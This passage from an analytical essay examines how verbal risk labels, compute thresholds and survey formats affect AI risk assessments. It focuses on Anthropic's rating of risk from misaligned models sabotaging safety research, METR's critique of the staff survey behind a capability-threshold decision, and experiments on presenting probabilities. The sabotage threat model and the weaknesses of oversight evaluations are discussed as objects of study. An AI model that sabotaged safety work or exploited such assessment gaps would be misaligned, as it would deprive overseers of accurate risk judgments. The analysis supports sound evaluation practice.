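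A simpler option for a company at its next assessment would be to have one team choose the index and baseline and write down an estimate before anyone told them the threshold. Most qualified people now know that the threshold is 2, so the company would have to ask for a rate in unfamiliar units, such as index points a month, and convert it afterwards.

### From "very low" to "low"

In the August report, Anthropic also changed its verbal rating of the risk that *misaligned* models, which act against their developers' intentions, will contribute to a catastrophe, for example by sabotaging safety research. It had used nearly the same words for this risk since 2025.

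| When | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Between February and August 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The October 2025 wording comes from a trial report on sabotage risk that Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote at Anthropic, and the February wording comes from Anthropic's report on the same risk. Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, and *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment, records that the risk had gone up. But the label stayed at "very low", and the increase appeared only in the words after it.

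Assessors who had anchored on the previous label might have qualified it like this when they should have replaced it. But "very low" covers a range, and the risk may have risen while staying within it. Outsiders can't tell which happened, because any boundary between the labels is not public. Mowshowitz writes that he doesn't think "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, which makes the conclusion "kind of vibey".

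In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". According to Mowshowitz, the company thought that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. A reader who saw only the two ratings would naturally conclude that the models had become more dangerous, when the change mostly reflected the company's lower confidence in its own assessment.

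This report has no cybersecurity category, so the incidents could count only under another heading, if at all. They are relevant to misalignment because the models did things nobody intended. But the report gives readers no rating of how much damage Claude models could do to computer systems.

The absence of numbers matters more because the overall rating depends on a chain of other verbal ratings. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claims that severe, widespread misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely", and that the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if it exists. To combine them, a reader has to multiply:

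chance of harm = chance of misalignment × chance that nobody prevents the harm

Someone who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 80% gets 0.01 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.2%. Someone who reads them as 5% and 60% gets 0.05 × (1 − 0.6), or 2%. Both readings are plausible, yet the results differ by a factor of ten. Mowshowitz also points out that one of the claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and the total risk can hardly be very low if part of it is low.

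People drew different conclusions from the new rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* put the increase in its headline, then explained that the risk was still low but not as low as before. A blog post for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that two of four ratings had gone up and that neither had risen above "low". Mowshowitz was inclined to call the risk "medium". His disagreement went beyond the label, because he had read the arguments closely and found several weaker than he expected.

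In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. A single word like "low" can't convey that distinction, which matters for anyone planning ahead because those limits will disappear as models improve. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though METR reports that the company removed nothing and that no conclusions changed.

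SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) misreported what the rating covered. It said the change applied to "smaller hazards", as opposed to catastrophic ones such as biological weapons, but Anthropic was rating the risk of sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely. SC Media was summarising another outlet's story, so the mistake may have arisen at either step. Reporting the rating as "low" without explaining what it measured was enough to cause the mistake, which had nothing to do with the number of levels or with anchoring.

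A boundary effect would make readers respond more strongly to the change from "very low" to "low" than to the earlier increase within "very low". The August change made headlines, but the same report revealed a powerful unreleased model and discussed recent security incidents, either of which was newsworthy by itself.

The report also retroactively raised a February rating from "very low" to "low", because Anthropic had discovered that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for some of its contractors for eleven months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, most coverage led with the misalignment rating. If moving from one risk label to another were what drew attention, both changes should have attracted similar interest, so the difference in coverage is weak evidence against that explanation. Timing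 may explain the difference, since the misalignment rating described the latest models and the other change corrected a past rating. Journalists may also have followed Axios, which had obtained a comment from the company. The Next Web's own headline mentioned the 133 million chats but not the rating.

### Lines drawn in training computation

Thresholds based on computation should be easier to apply than thresholds based on judgment, because one can count operations. Companies have used them mostly to decide when to test. In 2023 OpenAI planned to repeat its evaluations whenever effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. Anthropic chose to test after a fourfold increase, or after a set number of months of improvements made since a model's main training. It raised that number from three to six in October 2024, because the shorter period had led staff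 to test often at the expense of thoroughness.

This kind of threshold is unlikely to distort anyone's view of a model, because it doesn't indicate how dangerous the model is. But it can still leave gaps in assessment. A model with 3.9 times the effective compute of its predecessor could go without a full assessment until the six months were up, while one with 4.1 times would get one immediately.

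A reader who knows how only one law labels a model could easily take that label for a finding about the model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is therefore labeled a systemic risk in the EU but gets no label in California, although it is equally dangerous in both places. Readers who knew this would see that the labels depend on where lawmakers drew the line.

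Developers might also stop training a model just below a legal threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. This would resemble the restaurants that only just earned an A, except that the developer would be changing the model itself, not only its score. The developer would be responding to incentives, not necessarily misjudging anything. Researchers could look for an unusual number of models just under 10^25 operations after the EU adopted its law in 2024, and compare developers that sell in Europe with those that don't. This would require reliable figures for training computation, which companies often keep secret. Anthropic, for example, doesn't allow its outside reviewers to reveal a model's architecture, cost or size.

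Researchers could study bias in regulators by looking at decisions where the law leaves them some freedom, such as the European Commission's decisions on exceptions to the 10^25 line. Suppose that two models have similar test results, but one used 0.9 × 10^25 operations and the other 1.1 × 10^25. A Commission that looked only at the evidence of danger would usually treat them alike. If it almost always followed the threshold and treated such models differently, a boundary effect could explain this, but so could a small staff with too little time to examine exceptions, or lawyers who would rather defend a number in court than a judgment.

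Other laws let the companies define their own risk levels. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the EU have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. An official who receives several of these frameworks will have to decide which company's models deserve attention first, even though the companies use words such as "Critical" differently.

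## The staff survey behind an Anthropic threshold decision

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded, mainly from a survey of sixteen employees, that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. METR saw the survey's questions and published a detailed critique, which makes this case the closest thing to direct evidence of how answer options and wording might affect a decision about an AI threshold. It wasn't an experiment, though, because there was no second version of the survey to compare with the first.

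### Why the decision rested on opinions

Anthropic had built automated tests to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. A model that scored below a preset mark clearly couldn't do the job, and one that scored higher needed a closer look. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 reached most of these marks. On a set of small research projects it scored 0.612, just above the mark of 0.6. On another test it made a piece of code run 427 times as fast, using experimental *scaffolding*, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. A human expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speed-up.

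The tests could therefore no longer settle the question, so Anthropic surveyed its staff. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz responded with "Yikes", although he agreed with the decision to release the model and thought other companies' systems were worse.

Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case about misalignment risks. Anthropic had already promised to publish that case whether or not Opus 4.6 crossed the threshold, so it had less reason than usual to want a particular answer.

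### Five answers that changed

Anthropic surveyed staff on whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models. This one included other staff, such as people who maintain infrastructure, because the heaviest users may have jobs that are unusually easy to automate. But people who use a model less also know less about what it can do.

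Eleven of the sixteen said a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers. Several had also said things that conflicted with those answers, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

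METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrects this account. One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different".

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible |
| After the follow-up | 15 below 50%, 1 with no direct answer |
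| Risk Report, table of evidence | "None of the participants" thought the model met the threshold |
| Risk Report, summary | Risk from automated research is "very low" |

The system card reported that nearly a third of the staff had at first given a higher answer, but someone who read only the Risk Report would not have known this. In its original review, METR called the miscount a significant issue. It dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

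The follow-up could also change the result in only one direction, because nobody contacted the eleven people who said "unlikely". If two of them had misread the question too, and really thought that the model would probably qualify, their answers would still have stood. Contacting all sixteen people would have given both kinds of mistake the same chance of being found. METR rated the follow-up a minor issue. It noted that employees might find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form, but it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries that Anthropic shared.

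### What "below 50%" leaves out

The lowest answer on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all sixteen people had chosen it straight away, their beliefs could have been very different:

| What the sixteen people believe | Answers of "below 50%" | Average belief |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone thinks the chance is 1% | 16 | 1% |
| Eight think it is 1%, eight think it is 45% | 16 | 23% |
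| Everyone thinks it is 40% | 16 | 40% |

A larger survey wouldn't fix this, because 1,600 people who all put the chance at 40% would still choose the lowest answer.

The spread of the staff's estimates would give some clue to their average. If the estimates averaged 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, about five of the sixteen would be above 50%, which matches the first answers. A much lower average would also match them if five people misunderstood the question. Anthropic's conversations with the five support the second explanation, though we can't tell which is right from the answers alone.

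Staff could give any number when estimating how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity, and their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Those who gave the lowest answer to the replacement question could have disagreed similarly without the survey showing it.

The lost detail matters more for a risk rating than for a threshold. An answer of "below 50%" was enough for Anthropic to judge that the model probably hadn't crossed the threshold, but to call the risk "very low", it needed to know how far below. Suppose that a model able to replace researchers would have a 1 in 50 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and any other model would have no chance. The overall risk would then be 0.02% if there were a 1% chance that the model could replace researchers, and 0.8% if there were a 40% chance. Anthropic designed the survey to help decide about the threshold, then used the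 result to support the risk rating as well.

METR rated the survey's coarse options a significant issue. It gave the same rating to Anthropic's heavy reliance on the survey, because METR's own trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can judge how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical of people's guesses about what a model they had barely used could do with better tools.

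The loss of detail is visible from the form itself and would occur even if every employee had a precise belief and chose the matching answer, so it is not partition dependence. Detecting partition dependence would take a second version of the survey with a different list of answers.

For example, half the staff could choose among "unlikely", "likely" and "already possible", while the other half saw "unlikely" divided into "below 1%" and "1% to 50%". Spreading probability evenly across the options would put one third of it below 50% on the first list and half on the second. If noticeably more people in the second group chose an answer below 50%, the extra option would be the likely cause. METR has proposed adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". This would add the missing detail but might also make models look slightly less capable. METR's alternative, letting people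 enter any percentage, avoids that problem because there is no list.

### A form that hinted at the answer

The survey was called "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where "ASL 4" refers to the next of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs "on ruling out or in ASL-4". The most important question was in a table labeled as covering capabilities that a replacement would have and "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

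METR thought the survey's title and opening might make staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled the level out, and that the table's label might anchor them toward understating what the model could do. It rated both issues minor, and it didn't object to telling staff what the survey was for.

Unlike the anchors in the estimation experiments described earlier, the label contained no number, but employees could have read it as a hint about what the company expected. They might reasonably have trusted that hint, since whoever wrote the form had probably seen the test results. But Anthropic was asking for its staff's own impressions, and anyone who deferred to the form would only have repeated the company's expectation. Employees may also have known which answer would make the release simpler, which would have pushed them toward the same answer.

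Five people gave higher answers despite the wording, so any effect it had was not overwhelming. Measuring it would take a neutral version of the form and far more people. If neutral wording raised the share of higher answers from 31% to 50%, a study would need about 105 employees in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The form asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, but the Risk Report left out that word too. This slightly overstated the result, since a model that falls short with modest improvements might succeed with major ones. Some respondents did think Opus 4.6 could already do the job with powerful enough scaffolding.

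### Why METR never used its top grade

METR sorted its disagreements into three grades. A *minor* issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A *significant* one creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't affect that conclusion, and a *critical* one probably does affect it. The updated review lists four significant issues, three minor ones and no critical ones.

METR says it chose "significant", the middle grade, because it agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, and under its definitions an issue that leaves the main conclusion standing can't be critical. A compromise effect is also possible, but METR's explanation is simpler. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, which could have encouraged milder grades, but METR reports that the company removed nothing.

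METR based its agreement largely on other evidence. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared data with METR, including examples of the model's mistakes. Without this other evidence, METR says, it would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the issues critical.

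The same flaw can therefore get a different grade depending on what else is known. If Anthropic had used the same survey for a model it had not released, there would have been no evidence from months of public use, and the coarse answer options might have counted as critical. METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate and that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but a reader who sees "no critical issues" could easily think Anthropic's argument was mostly sound.

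Much of the evidence that reassured METR appeared after Anthropic had made its decision, so the fact that the conclusion held up is only weak evidence that the survey was good. Even a perfect survey would not have been enough because, as METR pointed out, AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing researchers, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the overall direction.

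### The next survey

METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either finer answer options or percentages that participants enter themselves. It also asked Anthropic to report how long participants had used the model and what access they had, and to track earlier signs of acceleration, such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

Anthropic's next survey asked eighteen people about Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card came out in April 2026. METR's review was not yet public, but METR had sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements on 25 March. One respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that a "clarifying dialogue" would have lowered these numbers, but it didn't hold one.

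| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Already a replacement, first answers | 2 | 1 |
| Likely, or a 50% chance, within three months, first answers | 3 | 4 |
| Higher answers in the company's final count | 0 | 5 |

The final counts rose from none to five, but the first answers hardly changed, at 31% of staff for Opus 4.6 and 28% for Mythos Preview, even though Mythos Preview was much more capable. With so few people surveyed, the true shares could plausibly be from about 14% to 56% for Opus 4.6 and from 13% to 51% for Mythos Preview, so a large increase could have gone unnoticed. The two surveys may also have worded the question differently.

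Anthropic wrote that the results were "consistent with" Mythos Preview not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. In *Claude Mythos the System Card*, Mowshowitz objects that the right test is whether the results are *inconsistent* with the model being a replacement. He thinks they are consistent with it. This reading leaves out a stray "not" that a commenter spotted in his wording.

Whether he is right depends on how staff would respond to a model that could do the job. Suppose 20% of them would give a higher answer for a model that couldn't. If 60% would do so for one that could, five higher answers out of eighteen would be about 34 times as likely with the weaker model, which would be strong evidence that the model couldn't do the job. If only 35% would, the result would be about equally likely with either model and would be almost no evidence either way. The result would have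 been easier to interpret if Anthropic had set a threshold beforehand. For the Opus 4.6 survey, it had set none and expected only that a qualifying model would get "many affirmative responses".

Anthropic relied less on the second survey. It kept Mythos Preview below the threshold, which it had by then redefined, mainly because of the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on talking to employees and watching how they worked. It also began to measure acceleration from the model's scores on many benchmarks, which is similar to METR's last recommendation. METR had wanted a larger sample, but the second survey added only two participants, and Anthropic's account of it doesn't include the wording or answer options.

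It is unclear whether Anthropic has surveyed staff this way about later models or adopted METR's other proposals. By August, Anthropic was also using the problem-diagnosis test described earlier. Mowshowitz gives scores on that test of 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

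## Tests of ways to present graded risk

After the Anthropic survey, METR advised the company to let staff enter their own percentages. No known published experiment has tested how that change, or any other change in format, affects judgments about frontier AI. But researchers have tested new formats for flood risks, climate reports, intelligence forecasts and evaluations of government programmes, sometimes with the officials who use such information. Several formats improved understanding. It is less clear whether they also lead to better decisions, because few of the experiments measured decisions and almost none measured real ones.

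### Relabelling the levels of a risk matrix

The UK government's National Risk Register sorts dangers such as floods into five levels of likelihood, each about five times as high as the one before. In 2017 the register numbered its levels from 1 to 5. If level 1 stands for one unit of likelihood, a risk that falls from level 5 to level 4 drops by about 500 units (from 625 to 125), while one that falls from level 2 to level 1 drops by about 4. Someone who saw just the level numbers might think both risks had improved equally.

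*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 people in the UK, to find a clearer format. In the first, 1,426 people answered 18 questions comparing flood risks. They averaged 7.6 correct answers with a standard matrix, 7.75 with a matrix whose cells grew larger as the risk increased, and 7.2 with either a matrix of square cells or a short paragraph of text. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, and the difference was only about half a question.

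In the second experiment, some people saw the levels labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. Everyone read that each level was five times the one before, so the new labels added no information. They still raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4, a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. The gain remained large when the researchers excluded questions that people could answer just by reading the labels.

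The labels helped readers of plain text too. With the new labels and a separate key, text readers scored 10.9 and people with a standard matrix scored 10.3. Text readers scored only 9.2 when the explanations were inside the sentences, perhaps because the sentences became too dense.

Sutherland and Protopopescu report scores of 7 out of 18 for the usual matrix and 11 for a redesign that combines new labels with growing cells. Almost all of that gain came from the labels. When the explanations were on the axes, the new labels raised the score for a standard matrix from 7.8 to 10.9, and adding growing cells raised it only to 11.1. The UK's 2020 register adopted the growing cells, the less effective of the two changes.

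When participants had to decide whether a city should reduce a flood's likelihood or its impact, they slightly preferred to reduce the impact, whichever format they saw. The lack of a difference between formats is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the second experiment, moving down one level on either scale cut the risk to a fifth of its previous value. Both choices were therefore equally good, so participants couldn't make a mistake that a better format might have prevented.

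AI companies would find this format hard to copy. OpenAI doesn't say how many times more dangerous a Critical model is than a High one, and probably nobody knows. An invented ratio would make the labels look more informative than they are. But companies could report measured results where they have them, such as "completed 60 of 100 attacks".

### Numbers beside words

Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military chiefs privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean good odds. The general who wrote the report said he had expected people to read the phrase as "not too good", as Friedman, Baker and colleagues recount in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017).

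The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, defines its probability terms to try to prevent misunderstandings. For example, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes an experiment with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group had the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw each range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

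FERN's news item *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of people read the IPCC's probability terms as intended, rising to 40% when the numbers were beside the words. People tended to read the terms as less extreme than the scientists meant. Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority took "very likely" to mean about 70%. The numbers helped most with the most extreme terms, doubling the share of correct readings.

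Even so, about 60% of the answers were wrong when the correct range was beside the word. Some participants may have answered with their own opinion of the climate instead of what the sentence meant. Printing a range next to "very low" in an AI company's risk report would probably reduce misreadings, but some board members might still misunderstand the term.

Another remedy is to define words as people already use them. Budescu's team asked Americans what the four terms meant in daily life and set new boundaries to match. In Australia and Britain, about 40% of participants' interpretations matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that such definitions also worked better than those of the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence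 Intelligence.

Part of this gain may be automatic, because the IPCC's ranges for its extreme terms were much narrower than people's own, and estimates are more likely to fall within a wider range. Wide ranges would also work poorly for catastrophic risks. For example, if people use "very unlikely" for anything below 15%, a definition based on that usage would give the same label to a 10% and a 0.01% chance of mass death.

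Budescu recommends always printing a numerical range beside each probability word and letting authors narrow the range when the evidence allows. An AI company could then write "very low (below 0.1%)" even if its general definition of "very low" included higher probabilities.

### The accuracy lost to coarse levels

Friedman and colleagues also measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when a few categories replace exact percentages. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people in the Good Judgment Project, part of a series of tournaments that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The forecasters answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

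The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bins and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin. With three equal bins, for example, a forecast of 95% became 83.3%. They then compared the accuracy of the original and rounded forecasts using the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

score = (forecast − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The table gives the median increase in error across the 380 questions.

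| Forecasters | 2 bins | 3 bins | 7 equal bins | 7 unequal bins used by US intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Untrained, working alone | 9.9% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Trained, working in groups | 30.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| The best 2% ("superforecasters") | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% | 1.7% |

Most forecasters lost little accuracy with seven bins and noticeably more with three. The best forecasters lost the most, because their forecasts contained the most useful detail. They did much better with the unequal bins, which are narrow at the ends of the scale (5% or below and 95% or above).

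Narrow bins at the ends help because rounding does the most damage, proportionally, to forecasts of rare events. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster reports *r*, the average score is:

average score = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The second term is the error added by rounding. With three equal bins, forecasts of 2% and 25% both become 16.7%. Rounding more than doubles the average error for the event with a 2% chance (from 0.020 to 0.041), but raises it by only about 4% for the event with a 25% chance.

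Even the unequal bins are too coarse for the dangers that AI companies rate, since the lowest one includes both a 0.1% risk and a 4% risk. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, a blog post, argues for measuring precision in bits, a unit of information, instead of probability bins. Its reason, which matters for rare disasters, is that going from 1% to 2% doubles a risk, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes it.

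However, the researchers rounded the forecasts themselves, so the results don't show how people would have forecast if given only three options. The forecasters also made their predictions an average of 76 days before the questions closed, whereas AI companies are concerned with events that may be years away or may never happen. The results are more relevant to ratings such as "very low risk" than to capability levels such as High.

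People often object that numbers make guesses look rigorous. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested such concerns in survey experiments with national security professionals. Professionals who read numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. Their responses were more cautious, but not necessarily more accurate. When professionals estimated probabilities themselves, however, using numbers increased their overconfidence, particularly among those who performed worst.

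Numbers may therefore be safer for an AI company's readers than for its assessors, unless the assessors have some training, and a little may be enough. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

### Why an expert might prefer words

Experts who want to persuade have a reason to avoid numbers. An expert who knows that an event has a 57% chance would be lying if they wrote "66%", but they can write "probable" and let the reader assume 66%.

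*Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) tested online, with 500 pairs of people, whether incentives affect the choice between words and numbers. One person in each pair, the sender, knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, and the other had to guess that chance from the sender's message. When senders earned more for an accurate guess, they preferred words to numbers 14% of the time. When they earned more for a high guess or for a low one, that share rose by 25 percentage points.

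Most senders who had a reason to exaggerate still gave honest numbers. In 76% of cases, their number strayed from the truth by no more than three points in the direction that benefited them. Those who preferred words slanted their words more than their numbers. Receivers guessed 22.7 points higher when their sender gained from a high guess than when the sender gained from a low one. Receivers who knew what their sender stood to gain didn't allow for it enough.

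The same thing happened with real research findings. Policymakers Lab's summary of the study, *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, reports that 145 social scientists described the effects of real policies to 66 policymakers. The scientists used words instead of numbers 12.5% of the time when they were rewarded for accuracy and 41% of the time when they were rewarded for persuasion. The policymakers' estimates were 22% higher when the scientist gained from a high estimate.

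Letting senders report a range didn't remove the temptation to slant their reports. Thaler and colleagues had other senders choose between a single number and a ten-point range, such as 55–65%. Incentives to persuade made them 30 percentage points more likely to choose the range. A sender who knew that the chance was 57% could truthfully report either 50–60% or 55–65%, and so could pick the more persuasive one. A published scale whose ranges don't overlap would prevent this, because 57% would fall into only one of them. Budescu also wants scales without overlaps, but he proposes letting authors narrow a range, which would give them back some of this freedom.

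A company that hopes to release a model is in a similar position to the senders who were paid to persuade. Anthropic may have written "very low" because it had no number it trusted, rather than to hide one. But telling readers about the company's interest in the answer would probably not be enough to protect them. The research summary suggests reporting words and numbers together, but the experiments didn't test this.

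### Softening a statistical cut-off

By convention, scientists call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below a threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. P-values of 0.04 and 0.06 are nearly equal as evidence, but researchers often treat the first as a discovery and the second as a failure.

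Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020), in *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, asked 113 researchers how confident they were that a drug increased body weight, using a slider from 0 to 1. Each person saw results in four formats:

- text that gave the p-value and the other main figures
- a standard 95% confidence interval, drawn as a line with a bar at each end
- a gradient, in which the colour faded away beyond the 95% limits
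- a "violin", which also faded but was widest in the middle and narrow at the ends

Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that average confidence dropped by 0.29 between p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 with the standard interval, and by 0.15 with the gradient and the violin. The drop with text was in between, so replacing a p-value with a standard interval made the boundary effect worse.

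Even a drop of 0.15 in confidence is far too large. A person with no prior opinion about the drug should assign a probability of roughly 1 − p/2 to its effect being positive. That probability is 0.98 for a p-value of 0.04 and 0.97 for 0.06, a drop of 0.01. Confidence on a slider is not quite the same as a probability, but that can't explain a drop 15 times as large. Expertise did not obviously help, since the largest drops were among specialists in statistics and machine learning.

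An AI company could use a fading band to show the uncertainty in a test score near a threshold. Claude Opus 4.6 only just passed the threshold on Anthropic's set of small research projects, and a band that extended across it would show that the model's true ability might be on either side. This would probably reduce the boundary effect without removing it. It might have no effect on decisions, which this experiment didn't test, because the researchers in it only said how confident they were.

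### Officials who read evidence

Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested senior employees of 22 US government agencies. Each official read descriptions of six imaginary programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would support funding each one. The descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it affected the outcomes that mattered most.

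The officials responded too weakly to these differences. Toma and Bell measured the response as an *elasticity*, which is 1 if a programme with ten times the impact is worth ten times as much to the official. The average was 0.33, so ten times the impact multiplied the value by only about 2.1 (10^0.33).

Two simple aids made officials' valuations more sensitive to a programme's impact. When officials saw two similar programmes side by side, the elasticity of value with respect to impact rose by 0.26, so they valued a programme with ten times the impact about 3.9 times as highly. When they saw the yearly cost per person affected, which they could have worked out from figures they already had, the elasticity rose by 0.20 and the corresponding ratio was about 3.4. In a similar experiment with 500 members of the public, using both aids together roughly doubled the benefit.

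The improvement suggests that officials had found the comparison difficult, because any good reason not to value programmes in proportion to their impact, such as a limited budget, would apply in every format. People who read AI evaluations could have the same trouble with a model that is ten times as good at finding software flaws as its predecessor. Showing both models' results side by side in a table might help, but it could also anchor readers on the older model, especially if the table included that model's risk level.

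Officials also pay little attention to how good the evidence is. In November 2025, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026), in *What policymakers want*, asked 1,713 local government employees and officials in the US to choose between imaginary programmes, using tables with 15 facts about each. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. The quality of the evidence mattered much less:

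| Change in the evidence | Change in recommendations, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | +2.2 (not statistically significant) |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
| Statistically significant result instead of an insignificant one | +4.2 |

Officials thought that programmes with large effects had better evidence behind them, although the researchers had assigned effect size and evidence quality at random. If readers of AI evaluations do the same, they may assume that a dramatic result came from a careful test. They may also fail to notice when a reassuring result came from a test in which nobody tried hard to bring out the model's abilities. A line in the report about the test's quality might not correct either mistake.

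The wording of an effect influenced officials more than the evidence for it. They were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave the effect as a percentage change instead of in percentage points or standard deviations. In the eviction scenario, a fall from 6% to 4.5% could appear as 25%, 1.5 percentage points or half a standard deviation. Likewise, a rise in a cyberattack's success rate from 2% to 3% can be reported as an increase of 50% or of one percentage point. Including the 2% and 3% would let readers see where the 50% came from.

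Only 0.7% of the people the researchers emailed took part, and over 70% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, so other officials might respond differently. In pilot studies, officials' choices did not differ systematically between tables with fewer than 10 facts and tables with more than 20.

Elected politicians respond to wording too. In a Danish-led experiment, 1,406 Italian local politicians read about the quality of school meals, then chose how much to change the meal fees. Those who read that 10% of meals failed national standards wanted to raise fees by an average of 4.5%. Those who read that 90% met the standards wanted to raise them by 3.6%, and those who read both figures by 3.8%. Showing the figures as a chart did not significantly reduce the effect of the wording, but it made politicians more likely to leave the fees unchanged (20% compared with 14%).

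Readers of an AI report could therefore decide differently if they read "safeguards blocked 90% of attacks" than if they read "10% of attacks got through". The Italian politicians who saw both positive and negative figures responded much like those who saw only the positive ones, though giving both seems sensible.

### Correcting estimates afterwards

A company could also keep its format and correct the answers. Clemen and Ulu proposed a way to do this for partition dependence in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, using the weighted-average model described earlier. For yes-or-no questions, the even split is always one half, so it adds the same amount to every answer, and subtracting one answer from another removes that amount.

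Suppose the evidence gives a 7% chance that a model is High and a 3% chance that it is Critical. An assessor who gives the even split a weight of 0.3 will answer three separate yes-or-no questions like this:

- High or above: 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 22%
- Critical: 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 17.1%
- High but not Critical: 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.07 = 19.9%

The first two answers imply that the chance of "High but not Critical" is 22% − 17.1%, or 4.9%, but the assessor said 19.9% when asked directly. The 15-point gap is half the weight, so the weight is 0.3. The analyst can then correct the answer for Critical as in the earlier example: (0.171 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 3%.

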